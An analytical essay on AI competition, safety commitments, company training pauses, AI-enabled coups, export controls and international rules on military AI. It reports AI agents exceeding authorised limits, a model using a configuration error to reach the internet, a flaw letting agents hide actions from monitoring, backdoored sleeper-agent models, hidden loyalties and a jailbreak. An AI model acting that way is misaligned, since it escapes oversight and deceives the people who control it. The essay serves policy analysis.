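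Anthropic made the clearest change on 24 February 2026, when a new version of its responsible scaling policy took effect. The company had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

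This is the strongest documentary evidence that competition weakened a safety commitment, because the company made its restraint depend on its position in the race. The condition may also be hard to meet, since recent leads among American firms have lasted only about two to four months. The company was founded on the idea of using its lead for safety, but it had decided that its lead might be too small for that.

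Other explanations fit too. Anthropic said that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had not acted as it had hoped, and that no company could meet some of the highest security requirements alone. The company may have honestly changed its judgement after more than two years of trying to apply the policy. The law may also have played a part, because since January 2026 California has been able to fine large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. This gives any company a reason to remove promises it might not keep. The new policy also added regular public reports on risk, so it was not simply a retreat.

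### Where companies stopped work

In the summer and autumn of 2026, companies that had said they could not easily stop alone did stop some of their work. Each case followed incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their developers authorised:

- In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its newest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
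- Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer and stopped some outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.
- In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.
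- OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions gave competitors time to catch up. OpenAI's two pauses totaled about 25 days, or roughly 20 to 40 percent of a lead of two to four months, though some of its research continued. Google kept releasing frontier models while OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

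Monitoring takes less computing power at any one time but continues indefinitely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing power needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. If all of a company's work needed that much extra computing power, the same chips would do about 17 percent less work. For a company whose computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, that equals a delay of about seven weeks.

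Competition therefore does not always override safety. But the pauses are weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than they seem, because the companies had other strong reasons to stop. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Another breach could have brought lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers. Businesses might also refuse to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, even if no regulator objected. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in August, which also reduced the competitive disadvantage of stopping for each of them.

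The companies acted after something had gone wrong. This shows that they respond to visible failures, but not that they would give up as much time to prevent a failure nobody had seen yet. Competition may even have contributed to the original incidents by encouraging the companies to test powerful agents before their security was ready, but no public evidence settles whether it did.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether competition cut the September pause short. OpenAI says it used the time to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its test environments, and that it fixed the weaknesses they found before resuming. On 22 October, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it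 had patched all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times.

OpenAI has since turned some of the emergency measures into rules. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI admits that the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". If the requirements last through a period without incidents while rivals keep releasing models, they will be much better evidence of restraint than a pause during a crisis.

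By 1 December OpenAI was also asking for shared limits. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the company proposed making developers prove their safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not lose out commercially. OpenAI said it had paused in September despite the competitive disadvantage. A leading company was therefore saying directly that the market puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. But OpenAI has an interest in making its sacrifice look large and in rules that would slow its rivals, and the article gives no figure for what the pause cost.

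### Data that could separate competition from other causes

The evidence consists of a few company decisions, each with several possible causes, and nobody can see what the same company would have done without rivals. Companies could help separate these causes by recording, for each frontier model, when training ended, which tests they planned, which they dropped, how many hours testers spent, what the testers found, when the model went on sale, and which rival releases they expected at the time.

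Researchers could then study what happens when a competitor releases a strong model without warning. For example, a company might normally test both its coding models and its scientific models for 40 days. After a rival's surprise release of a coding model, it tests its next coding model for 25 days and its next scientific model for 35. Better testing tools might explain the five days that both lost. The coding model's additional ten-day loss is a rough estimate of the effect of competition, because only that model faced the new rival.

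The comparison would have to account for how much each model differed from the one before, since a minor update needs less testing. It would also have to count the problems found after release. If the coding models had no more of these than before, the lost days may not have mattered.

Studying decisions to pause requires different records: what the company's own rules required, who argued for and against stopping, whether anyone mentioned a rival, and what evidence persuaded the company to resume. Cases in which safety staff asked for a delay and did not get one would be especially informative. Companies rarely publish those, so a record built from announced pauses will make them look more careful than they are. The evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to admit could collect such records in confidence and publish totals. But there are only a handful of frontier companies, and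 few releases surprise them, so it could take years to distinguish a real loss of ten days from chance.

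## What would the winner do with its power?

People who argue for winning outright, or for leading in order to make AI safe, assume that the world would be better off if the right side won. By a side they usually mean a country, but only a few people in that country would control the most powerful AI, perhaps a president and his staff or the managers of one company. Their fellow citizens and other countries, including allies, would have to live with their decisions.

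### Seizing power with fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the danger of a coup at home. Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and those people can refuse. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. The 190 lawmakers who reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

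Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove this check. The most direct is for a head of state or a general to replace soldiers, police and civil servants with AI systems that obey him alone. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, each with an independent 80 percent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is about 11 percent. If perfectly obedient AI replaced eight of them, that chance would rise to 64 percent.

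AI could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company, or an engineer with enough access, could train a model to serve him secretly while behaving normally in tests. Armed forces and ministries would then install it without knowing this. If the model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

Experiments suggest this is technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023, and code with deliberate security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four teams tried to find an objective the researchers had hidden in a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, did not. A ministry that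 rents a model from a company would usually have only the fourth team's level of access.

The last danger is that, for some months, a few people in a company or government might be the only ones able to use a model far better than any other at hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design. They could use it to gain more power until they were strong enough to stage a coup. The secrecy that protects a national lead against copying also makes this kind of exclusive access more likely.

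Besides a coup that begins with military robots, Davidson and colleagues consider an elected leader who uses AI to weaken courts, opponents and elections step by step, and a private group that builds its own armed forces.

### Safeguards at home

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and auditors to check the models for hidden loyalties. They also want several groups to have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that a government's overseers have tools as good as its own. They recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. They advise against merging AI development into one national project unless other dangers make that necessary.

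AI that refused unlawful orders could be a stronger check than people. In the example with ten commanders, the coup would always fail if the eight AI replacements reliably refused. But a leader who has declared an emergency or filled the courts with allies can make many orders lawful, and armed forces may not want weapons that can refuse orders.

The US government has already punished a supplier for setting limits. *Anthropic in talks with Trump administration to reverse AI model restrictions* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the company sued, alleging unlawful retaliation. This exposes a weakness in the advice to buy from several suppliers. Having several suppliers protects a government against a hidden loyalty in one company's model, but it also lets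 a government that dislikes one company's limits switch to a rival that sets fewer.

Sceptics can reply that democratic institutions and competing firms would resist. Congress would have to fund replacing soldiers over many years, which would give courts, newspapers and state governments time to object. American firms have recently held the lead in AI models for only two to four months at a time. If one company's managers used their model to attack the government's computers, defenders could use a rival's model to find the intrusion.

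This is a good reply for now, since no coup of this kind has happened and today's models could not run an army. The reply is less reassuring if AI research speeds up so much that a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming, or if the government merges the firms to beat China. Laws also need people to enforce them, and the danger is greatest if AI has replaced many of those people. A national lead is safer for the country's own citizens if several firms share it, so even people who want America to win have a reason to oppose a single American project.

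### Eighteen days without Fable 5

A leading country can also use its power abroad by deciding who gets its models. In June 2026 the United States briefly did so.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to selected organisations. Three days later, the company received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models running.

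The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that someone had shown officials a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic had added more safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

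Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Foreign customers could reasonably wonder how such a model would treat them when their interests conflicted with American ones.

Earlier American export controls focused on chips and the tools behind AI, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. This order restricted the AI itself and treated a German bank the same as a Chinese one. The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7* reports that Canada's leader saw the episode as a warning against relying on a few powerful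 American firms. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister now running for president, urged Europe to avoid "vassalisation", according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*.

At the G7 summit in France a few days later, European leaders sought access rather than confrontation. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, argued that sharing the best models would benefit both sides because European and American financial systems are connected. Diplomats discussed giving broader access to a group of "trusted partners", either countries or companies, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The partners could use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattack.

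The episode is weak evidence that a winner would exploit its allies. The apparent motive was fear of a security flaw, Americans lost the models too, and the ban lasted 18 days. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and users still had older Claude models and other companies' models. The episode is much stronger evidence that allies cannot count on an exemption. Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies relies on the leader sharing with its allies, but this order made no distinction between allies and rivals.

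It also shows why this power is hard to limit. A government that can block a dangerous model can also cut off a foreign customer, unless the law separates the two powers. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts.

### What middle powers can do

The obvious response is to build models at home. France's Mistral is Europe's leading AI company, but Semafor puts its expected valuation at about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", which are very large shared computing centres. The fund equals about 3 percent of what five American companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. European AI firms still depend heavily on American cloud services, chips and models, according to Reuters' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech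 world flocks to France* (2026). A European data centre that runs on Nvidia chips would protect its users from an order like June's, but not from a ban on further chip shipments.

Independence is expensive for users too. An executive at the consultancy Capgemini told Reuters that European cloud services can cost up to 40 percent more. A company that now spends €10 million a year on American cloud services might pay up to €4 million more a year to protect itself from a shutdown that may never happen.

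Middle powers, however, can protect themselves without matching the frontier. They can download open-weight models, which have been about four months behind the best closed ones this year, and nobody can switch off a copy they already have. This greatly limits what Washington can gain by withholding American models. But many of the best open models are Chinese, so an American ban might push allies towards Chinese technology and leave them dependent on Chinese companies continuing to publish new versions.

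Countries could also pool their compute. Together, countries other than the United States and China have about 18 percent of the world's new AI compute, nearly twice China's share. Some of that is probably in data centres that American companies own, and the rest belongs to dozens of countries that would have to agree on where to build, whose companies to favour and who could use the result. Pooling is more plausible for a few close partners than for middle powers as a whole.

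The strongest card for the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea is their place in the chip supply. A threat to withhold ASML's machines, TSMC's wafers or Korean memory would get Washington's attention, but it would be hard to carry out:

- American firms are these companies' most important customers for AI chips, so an embargo would damage the industry that gives the country its leverage.
- Taiwan buys its weapons from the United States, and South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops.
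- ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by restricting those.
- Chipmakers would keep using the ASML machines they have, so a ban on new ones would take a year or more to reduce output much, unless ASML also withdrew its engineers. Washington cut off Fable 5 in an evening.

So far the pressure has mostly gone the other way. The Dutch government restricted ASML's exports to China after years of American lobbying.

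A supplier is more likely to get concessions by offering continued cooperation than by threatening an embargo. It could ask for guaranteed notice before any cut-off, a promise to exempt allies, and copies of important models in data centres on its own soil. Such terms would have prevented most of the disruption in June. They would not make the middle powers equal to the United States. They would also be harder to obtain later if AI research accelerated, because a model four months out of date would then be a much poorer substitute and the United States would need the middle powers' goodwill less.

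### Whether the winner would share

American and British leaders made a similar bargain over the atomic bomb. Britain sent scientists to the Manhattan Project, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation would continue after the war. Congress, most of whose members did not know of the agreement, passed a law in 1946 that ended the cooperation. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 but regained close cooperation only in 1958, the year after its first hydrogen bomb tests. Even a close ally with a written promise had to build the weapon itself before the United States would share again, and few middle powers could build frontier AI themselves.

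Companies have also promised to share. The windfall clause, a profit-sharing pledge that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would apply only to extremely large profits. Suppose the clause took half of a firm's annual profits above 1 percent of world output (about $1.2 trillion). A firm that earned $5.2 trillion would give away $2 trillion, about $240 per person worldwide. Firms might sign because they think such profits are unlikely, so the pledge has a low expected cost today.

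The clause becomes difficult to enforce when the profits arrive. Bova and colleagues find that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, but a firm that has already won no longer needs its competitors to keep their side of the bargain. A government might enforce the clause against a company, but nobody could easily enforce one against a government with a decisive advantage.

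OpenAI has already replaced one promise to share very large profits. It had capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised everything above that to its non-profit parent. In its 2025 restructuring, it removed the cap and gave the parent about 26 percent of the company, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rose far enough. The new arrangement could be worth more to the public than the old one if OpenAI does moderately well, but much less if it earns the enormous profits the cap was meant for.

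A promise is more credible if the leader hands over something valuable before it wins. It could give other countries shares in its AI companies, or let them host a large part of the compute those companies need. Data centres abroad are harder to take back than shares, which a government can easily cancel. But the hosts could steal the models inside, so a country trying to protect its lead would hesitate to offer them.

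### Winning without control

All of this assumes that somebody controls the winning system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, identifies three risks of racing to AGI: a rival may pull ahead, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of AI. The paper compares the first two to the dangers of earlier arms races and calls the third new. A country that overtook its rivals and avoided a war would still have won nothing if it could not control its AI, because it would be as powerless against the system as everyone it had defeated.

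The paper also warns, as Katzke and Futerman do, that an American victory could end in dictatorship at home. Such a dictator would be especially likely to lose control of the AI, because he would have replaced the people who might refuse his orders, and those same people might have noticed that the AI was pursuing its own aims. Developers could use many of the same audits to check whether a model is secretly serving its maker or itself, because it would try to look obedient in both cases.

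## How does the rivalry shape international rules?

International rules could limit what a winner does with its power, but the governments negotiating them are also competing to win. This competition makes governments reluctant to regulate, divides the forums in which they meet, and lets exporters set standards by selling their technology. It can also lead to narrow agreements where rivals fear the same accident.

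### When safety rules look like a handicap

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Abiri (2025) quotes this line in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* as typical of how governments now talk about AI. About 60 countries, including China, France and India, signed the summit's statement in favour of inclusive and ethical AI. The United States and Britain refused, although the statement was non-binding. Fifteen months earlier, at Bletchley Park in England, both had joined China in a declaration on managing the risks of frontier models.

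Britain's refusal to sign the statement is weak evidence of competitive fear, because its government said the text was too vague about global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security. Vance's speech is better evidence, though he also objected to European rules that cost American companies money.

The European Union delayed some of its AI rules in 2026. Its AI Act puts special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help the police. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a new law that took effect six days earlier postponed them by 16 months. The law also gave makers of AI for regulated products, such as medical devices, an extra year, until August 2028.

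Fear of falling behind was one reason the EU delayed parts of the AI Act. In 2024 the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi told the European Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. Another reason was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. The law that introduced the delay kept the Act's duties for general-purpose models in place and added bans on some AI-generated sexual images. If the EU had mainly wanted to help its frontier developers, it would probably have relaxed the duties on models first, although most of the companies those duties affect are American.

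Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief behind such decisions the "Regulation Sacrifice", meaning that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He argues that it makes sense only under three assumptions, and he rejects all of them:

1. **A lead gained through speed will last.** Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months.
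2. **Safety rules slow innovation considerably.** He cites research on environmental rules, which finds that they usually do little harm to competitiveness and sometimes encourage better products.
3. **Extra speed protects a country more than the rules would.** Abiri expects deregulation to help hackers and propagandists first, then people trying to make biological weapons. In the long run, he thinks, it would leave countries racing to deploy AGI that they can't control.

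His reply to the first assumption is less convincing than it looks, because a lead that rivals can quickly erase is also easier to lose through delay. Research on environmental rules is also only an indirect guide to AI.

The effect of safety rules on a country's AI lead depends on how much they slow its developers. If the rules slowed American developers by 5 percent while China continued at full speed, a seven-month American lead would last almost 12 years. With a 20 percent slowdown, it would last about three. Even a government that cares a great deal about its lead can therefore accept a modest testing requirement.

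Defenders of deregulation can also reply that some of the rules were badly made. The EU, for example, was late in producing its standards. It also presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, but as training becomes more efficient, a growing number of dangerous models will fall below that threshold. These examples don't refute Abiri, who defends well-designed rules, but they show that a government can have good reasons to change a rule during a race.

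One way to tell whether a government is fixing its AI rules or weakening them is to look at what replaces the old ones. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems but kept them. Trump cancelled safety reporting requirements, and the later White House Accord is voluntary.

Even in Washington, appeals to the AI race with China don't always persuade lawmakers. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters warned the United States needed to avoid losing to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

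### Rival forums

American reluctance let China present itself as the champion of international cooperation. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its *AI Action Plan*, Premier Li Qiang announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. In it, China treats the United Nations as the main channel for negotiations, promises to help poorer countries develop AI and calls for common technical standards. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

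China would gain much from this. It is short of advanced chips, so it benefits from any principle that countries should share technology. Poorer countries, many of which buy Chinese technology, would also have a large majority in a body open to all countries. These benefits don't make the proposal insincere, but it doesn't offer to let outsiders inspect Chinese laboratories.

The United States rejects central control of AI. In September 2026, after the United States and China agreed to talks, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

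The UN General Assembly created two AI forums in August 2025. One is a panel of 40 scientists who review the evidence on AI each year. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can make binding rules, and both deal only with civilian AI. The United States still voted against the panel's membership, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to two in February 2026. Its objection is evidently not limited to bodies that could regulate American companies.

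India's AI Impact Summit that month drew wider support. Its declaration has 88 endorsers, including the United States and China, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026). It calls for broader access to AI, efficient energy use and trustworthy systems, mostly through voluntary measures led by industry. One of its main products is a shared online collection of tools and tests for trusted AI, which countries can choose whether to use. The declaration shows that the two rivals can still endorse the same text when it requires almost nothing of them.

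The division has causes besides rivalry. The United States and China were already competing hard in March 2024, when China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the UN. That July, the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries. The sharper break came with a new American administration that saw international oversight itself as a threat.

### Setting standards by selling technology

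A country that buys a foreign AI system also accepts the developer's choices, such as which requests the model refuses, what data it keeps and which chips it runs on. If enough countries buy the same system, those choices can become the standard without negotiation. The programme to export the American AI stack as one package relies partly on this effect.

In 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, after G42 had agreed to phase out Chinese equipment. The two companies also gave their governments security assurances. G42 changed its suppliers because it needed American chips and cloud services that it couldn't easily get elsewhere. A country that only wants a good chatbot has more alternatives, so the United States has less influence over it.

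Trump may also be undermining his own export programme. On 20 November 2026 he said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he meant it, foreign buyers could still rent American AI remotely, but they would lose the local data centres, which are the hardest part of the package to switch off. They already had reason to worry after Washington cut off Anthropic's best models in June.

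Safety rules for closed American models become less effective as China's open-weight models improve. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw them, add safeguards to existing copies or refuse a dangerous customer. A government may require strict safeguards in the models that companies sell in its country, but it will struggle to stop people from downloading a model without them. Competition is part of the cause, because Chinese companies publish their models to win users and developers.

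Chinese state media treat safety restrictions as a way to deny China access. In early September an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety limits to control AI and criticised Anthropic for keeping its most powerful models from China, according to Eastland in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The complaint is hard to dismiss because an American company can have a real safety reason for such a limit and also benefit from it commercially.

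Nobody has a good measure of how much exports influence foreign law. Sales figures show who uses a product but not whether the buyer has changed its rules. Large importers can also impose standards on exporters. Europe depends heavily on American AI, yet Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, although Meta refused.

### Agreements about shared dangers

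The clearest US–Chinese agreement on AI came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make because neither government had any known plan to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It also left both free to use AI in their early-warning systems, where a false alarm could mislead the person making the decision.

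During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a direct channel for serious incidents. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had discussed AI agents that behave in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

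These dangers give both governments a reason to talk. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government and respond. A quick warning could prevent that, and neither country would lose its place in the race.

The White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident, though, and the two governments have not explained who will run the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each would have to tell the other. A government whose company had lost control of a model might delay a warning that exposed a weakness to its main rival. The rival might also not answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese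 balloon.

The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea is a better model. It banned particular acts, such as simulating attacks by pointing guns at the other side's ships, and the two navies met every year to review it. A similar agreement on AI could list the events that require a warning, set a deadline of a few hours and name the offices responsible.

On 10 November, Bessent described a wider purpose for the dialogue, which he expected to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the two countries ever agreed on limits, shared testing methods would help each understand the other's evidence.

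Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in three ways during the interview, quoted by Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, and by Reuters:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
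- No "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

The broadest of these versions would cover the defensive guns that navies have used for decades to fire automatically at missiles approaching a ship. Under the narrowest, a commander could approve an operation once and then let AI choose thousands of targets. All three leave unclear whether the human has to make the decision or only take part in it.

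A written text might have settled this, but no written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. China's account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". That day, Trump, Xi and Putin did put another security principle in writing, jointly declaring that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

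The Chinese armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA. Liao expects commanders under wartime pressure to come to rely on AI recommendations unless both countries define which decisions must stay with people. American plans create the same problem. On 30 September, Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd.

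Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI did not reduce the wider competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent saw no contradiction between wanting to win the race and requiring human involvement in war. He may be right about launching a major operation, which no leader wants a machine to do alone. The two goals are harder to reconcile when a human check slows an army down and its opponent has dropped the check.

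### Military rules and who accepts them

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without further approval, and the operator may not know exactly what it will hit or when. Such weapons may or may not use AI. A drone that a person steers remotely isn't autonomous in this sense. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. These laws require armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

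No binding treaty sets specific limits on military AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is binding on countries that ratify it, but it excludes national defence. Other efforts have produced the following:

| Document | United States | China | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not binding |
| US political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Launched it | Did not endorse | Not binding |
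| Blueprint for action, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Not binding |
| Pathways to action, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not binding |
| Mandate on autonomous weapons, Geneva, 2026 | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus | Legal status of the result undecided |

Under the American declaration, countries should test military AI, train its users and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 countries have endorsed it. An early version also included a call for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States removed that provision from the final text.

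The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña documents come from the REAIM conferences on responsible military AI. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the latest, the A Coruña document, in February 2026. It contains 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Signatories include Britain, France, Germany, Ukraine, Turkey and Pakistan, according to ABC Color's *Más de 30 Estados firman un manifiesto* (2026).

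The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting tighter limits than their adversaries. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reports that tension between Washington and its European allies also made some countries hesitate, and that others disliked the more concrete commitments.

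The most serious attempt at binding rules is under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. But decisions under the convention need consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during a conference in Geneva the following month:

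1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the draft included weaker options, such as "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
3. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, it still called for negotiations on "prohibitions and restrictions" but no longer promised that the result would be binding.
4. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

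Løvold supports a treaty and blames Russia and the United States. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) also names Israel and says the three objected mainly to a binding result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more hopeful. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), she called the two-year mandate a "significant achievement" because the experts can still recommend a binding protocol. However, the states that removed the word "negotiate" will be able to block such a recommendation too.

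Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. China, Russia and the United States never joined the landmine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn from it, citing the threat from Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage some countries from buying them, but its members would face the same pressure to withdraw if an enemy outside the treaty used them successfully.

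### The strongest effect so far

Reluctance to regulate has had the largest effect so far. It contributed to the delay of legal duties in Europe and helped remove the promise of binding rules from the Geneva text. The agreements on shared dangers have not yet produced a procedure that officials could follow in an emergency. The forums are only partly divided, since the rivals still sign some of the same documents.

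In September 2026 the rivals even agreed on an American proposal to regulate lightly. Washington had planned to press the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said every member, including China and Russia, endorsed the resulting "Carolina Principles" at a meeting in North Carolina. Under the principles, governments should make rules for particular industries, avoid creating new AI regulators and consider the drawbacks of delaying useful products.

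The G20 principles aren't binding, so China can endorse them and keep its own extensive AI rules. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, supported innovation at the meeting but warned about recent attacks by uncontrolled models and asked for close international coordination. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told reporters that governments should regulate actual harm, not hypothetical harm. Business interests and national rivalry both pushed toward looser rules, so it is hard to say how much of the outcome came from fear of losing to a rival.

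Accidents may be starting to shift the balance toward joint rules. Trump rejected new guardrails in September, but after Shenzhen he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi. Technology outages in the United States had put him under pressure by then, according to KJZZ. He gave no details of the guardrails and told Fox News he would accept only "reasonable" rules that did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

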